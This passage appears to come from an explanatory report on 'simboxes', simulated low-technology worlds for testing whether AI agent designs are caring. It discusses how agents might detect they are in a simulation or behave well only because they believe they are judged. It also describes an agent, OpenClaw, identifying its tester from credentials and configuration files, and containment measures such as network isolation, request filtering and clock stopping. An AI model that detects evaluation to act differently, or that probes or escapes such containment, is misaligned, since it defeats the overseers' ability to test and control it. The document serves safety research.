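The agents grow up in a low-technology world, probably a fantasy setting, with no internet access and no words for computation or simulation. Magic replaces technology, so designers can test how inventive the agents are and how they handle dangerous powers without showing them a computer. In one proposed final test, the most successful agent can either die to bring all the others back to life or rule the world permanently at their expense.

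Agents generally stay in the simulation their whole existence. For most, the only information that leaves is a score, which may be a few bits or none. Cannell would release an agent's full knowledge only if the expected benefit was high enough compared with the risk. Human judges can read the agents' minds, but the agents never receive the judges' assessments.

Cannell argues that intelligence alone would not lead these agents to discover that they live in a simulation. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become another Plato, and would more likely have become a farmer. Cannell is more concerned about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death may act kindly for that reason, which spoils the test as much as knowing about the simulation would. Many human societies without computers have come to believe in a judge outside their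 world, so removing the word "simulation" may not keep agents from forming the same belief. Cannell proposes writing belief systems for the agents in which nobody judges them for kindness.

His plan also includes a way for outside knowledge to reach the agent, though he doesn't discuss it as one. The simplest simbox would be a text game run by a language model, and later language models would help generate whole worlds, down to the blades of grass. These models are trained on internet text. Work on the historical models trained only on old texts has shown that later knowledge is very hard to keep out, even when developers try. A modern model that invents a medieval village could easily give a villager a modern idea about disease.

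*Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic review, expresses fair confidence that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but moderate concern about what happens when they have other goals too. Its biggest concern is that simboxes won't get enough computing power to be realistic. A small village might be enough to identify many kinds of psychopathy, but showing how an agent treats outsiders takes a larger society. Cannell would save computation by simulating only what the agents can observe, but doing this badly can reveal to the agents that they are in a simulation.

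The reviewer also considers how large the world should appear. An agent in a tiny world may be less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world that seems vast, it might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the host couldn't simulate. The reviewer guesses that the simulation would then shut down. A commenter objects that a useful test needs other humanlike minds for the agent to live with, and doubts that anyone can create those without first copying human brains into computers.

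### Ignorance and usefulness

An agent that knows nothing about Earth can't do much work there. One raised in a world with magic would be no help with a tax return or a new vaccine. Chalmers acknowledged that many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on giving it access to the real world. *Security model* likewise says of ordinary software that "complete code isolation is, in fact, useless".

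Cannell tries to avoid the problem by testing designs more than individual agents. Developers would use simboxes to find a design that reliably produces caring agents, then train a new agent of that design for real-world use. The secrecy would end when that training began. The developers would also have to assume that a design that produced caring agents in a simbox would still do so when the agent learned from the internet. The simbox can't test this assumption because it withholds the knowledge of the outside world that the new agent would be trained on.

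Some narrow tasks, such as playing Go or controlling the legs of the Go1 robot, avoid the trade-off because the agent needs few facts about the outside world and can't interpret them. Designers of such agents have little to gain from secrecy measures, although a repeatable simulator would help them find bugs.

Most current AI agents are built on language models trained on text about simulations, cloud companies and AI tests. Designers can't remove that knowledge by changing the environment, but they can withhold particular facts, such as who is running the agent, what the passwords are and which employee set up the machine. In AISI's experiment, OpenClaw identified the institute from nothing more sophisticated than names, credentials and configuration files, which suggests withholding those first.

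Disconnecting the network also remains useful, because it stops the agent from sending information out as well as receiving it. If the task requires the internet, a separate program can check each request, as Cloudflare's does, and remove anything that identifies the operators. Stopping the clock makes Spectre-type attacks much harder, even for an agent that knows how they work.

Exact arithmetic contributes much less to secrecy here, because a language model would probably have guessed that it was running on an Nvidia chip. Determinism also lets investigators replay an incident exactly and see what the agent received before it acted.
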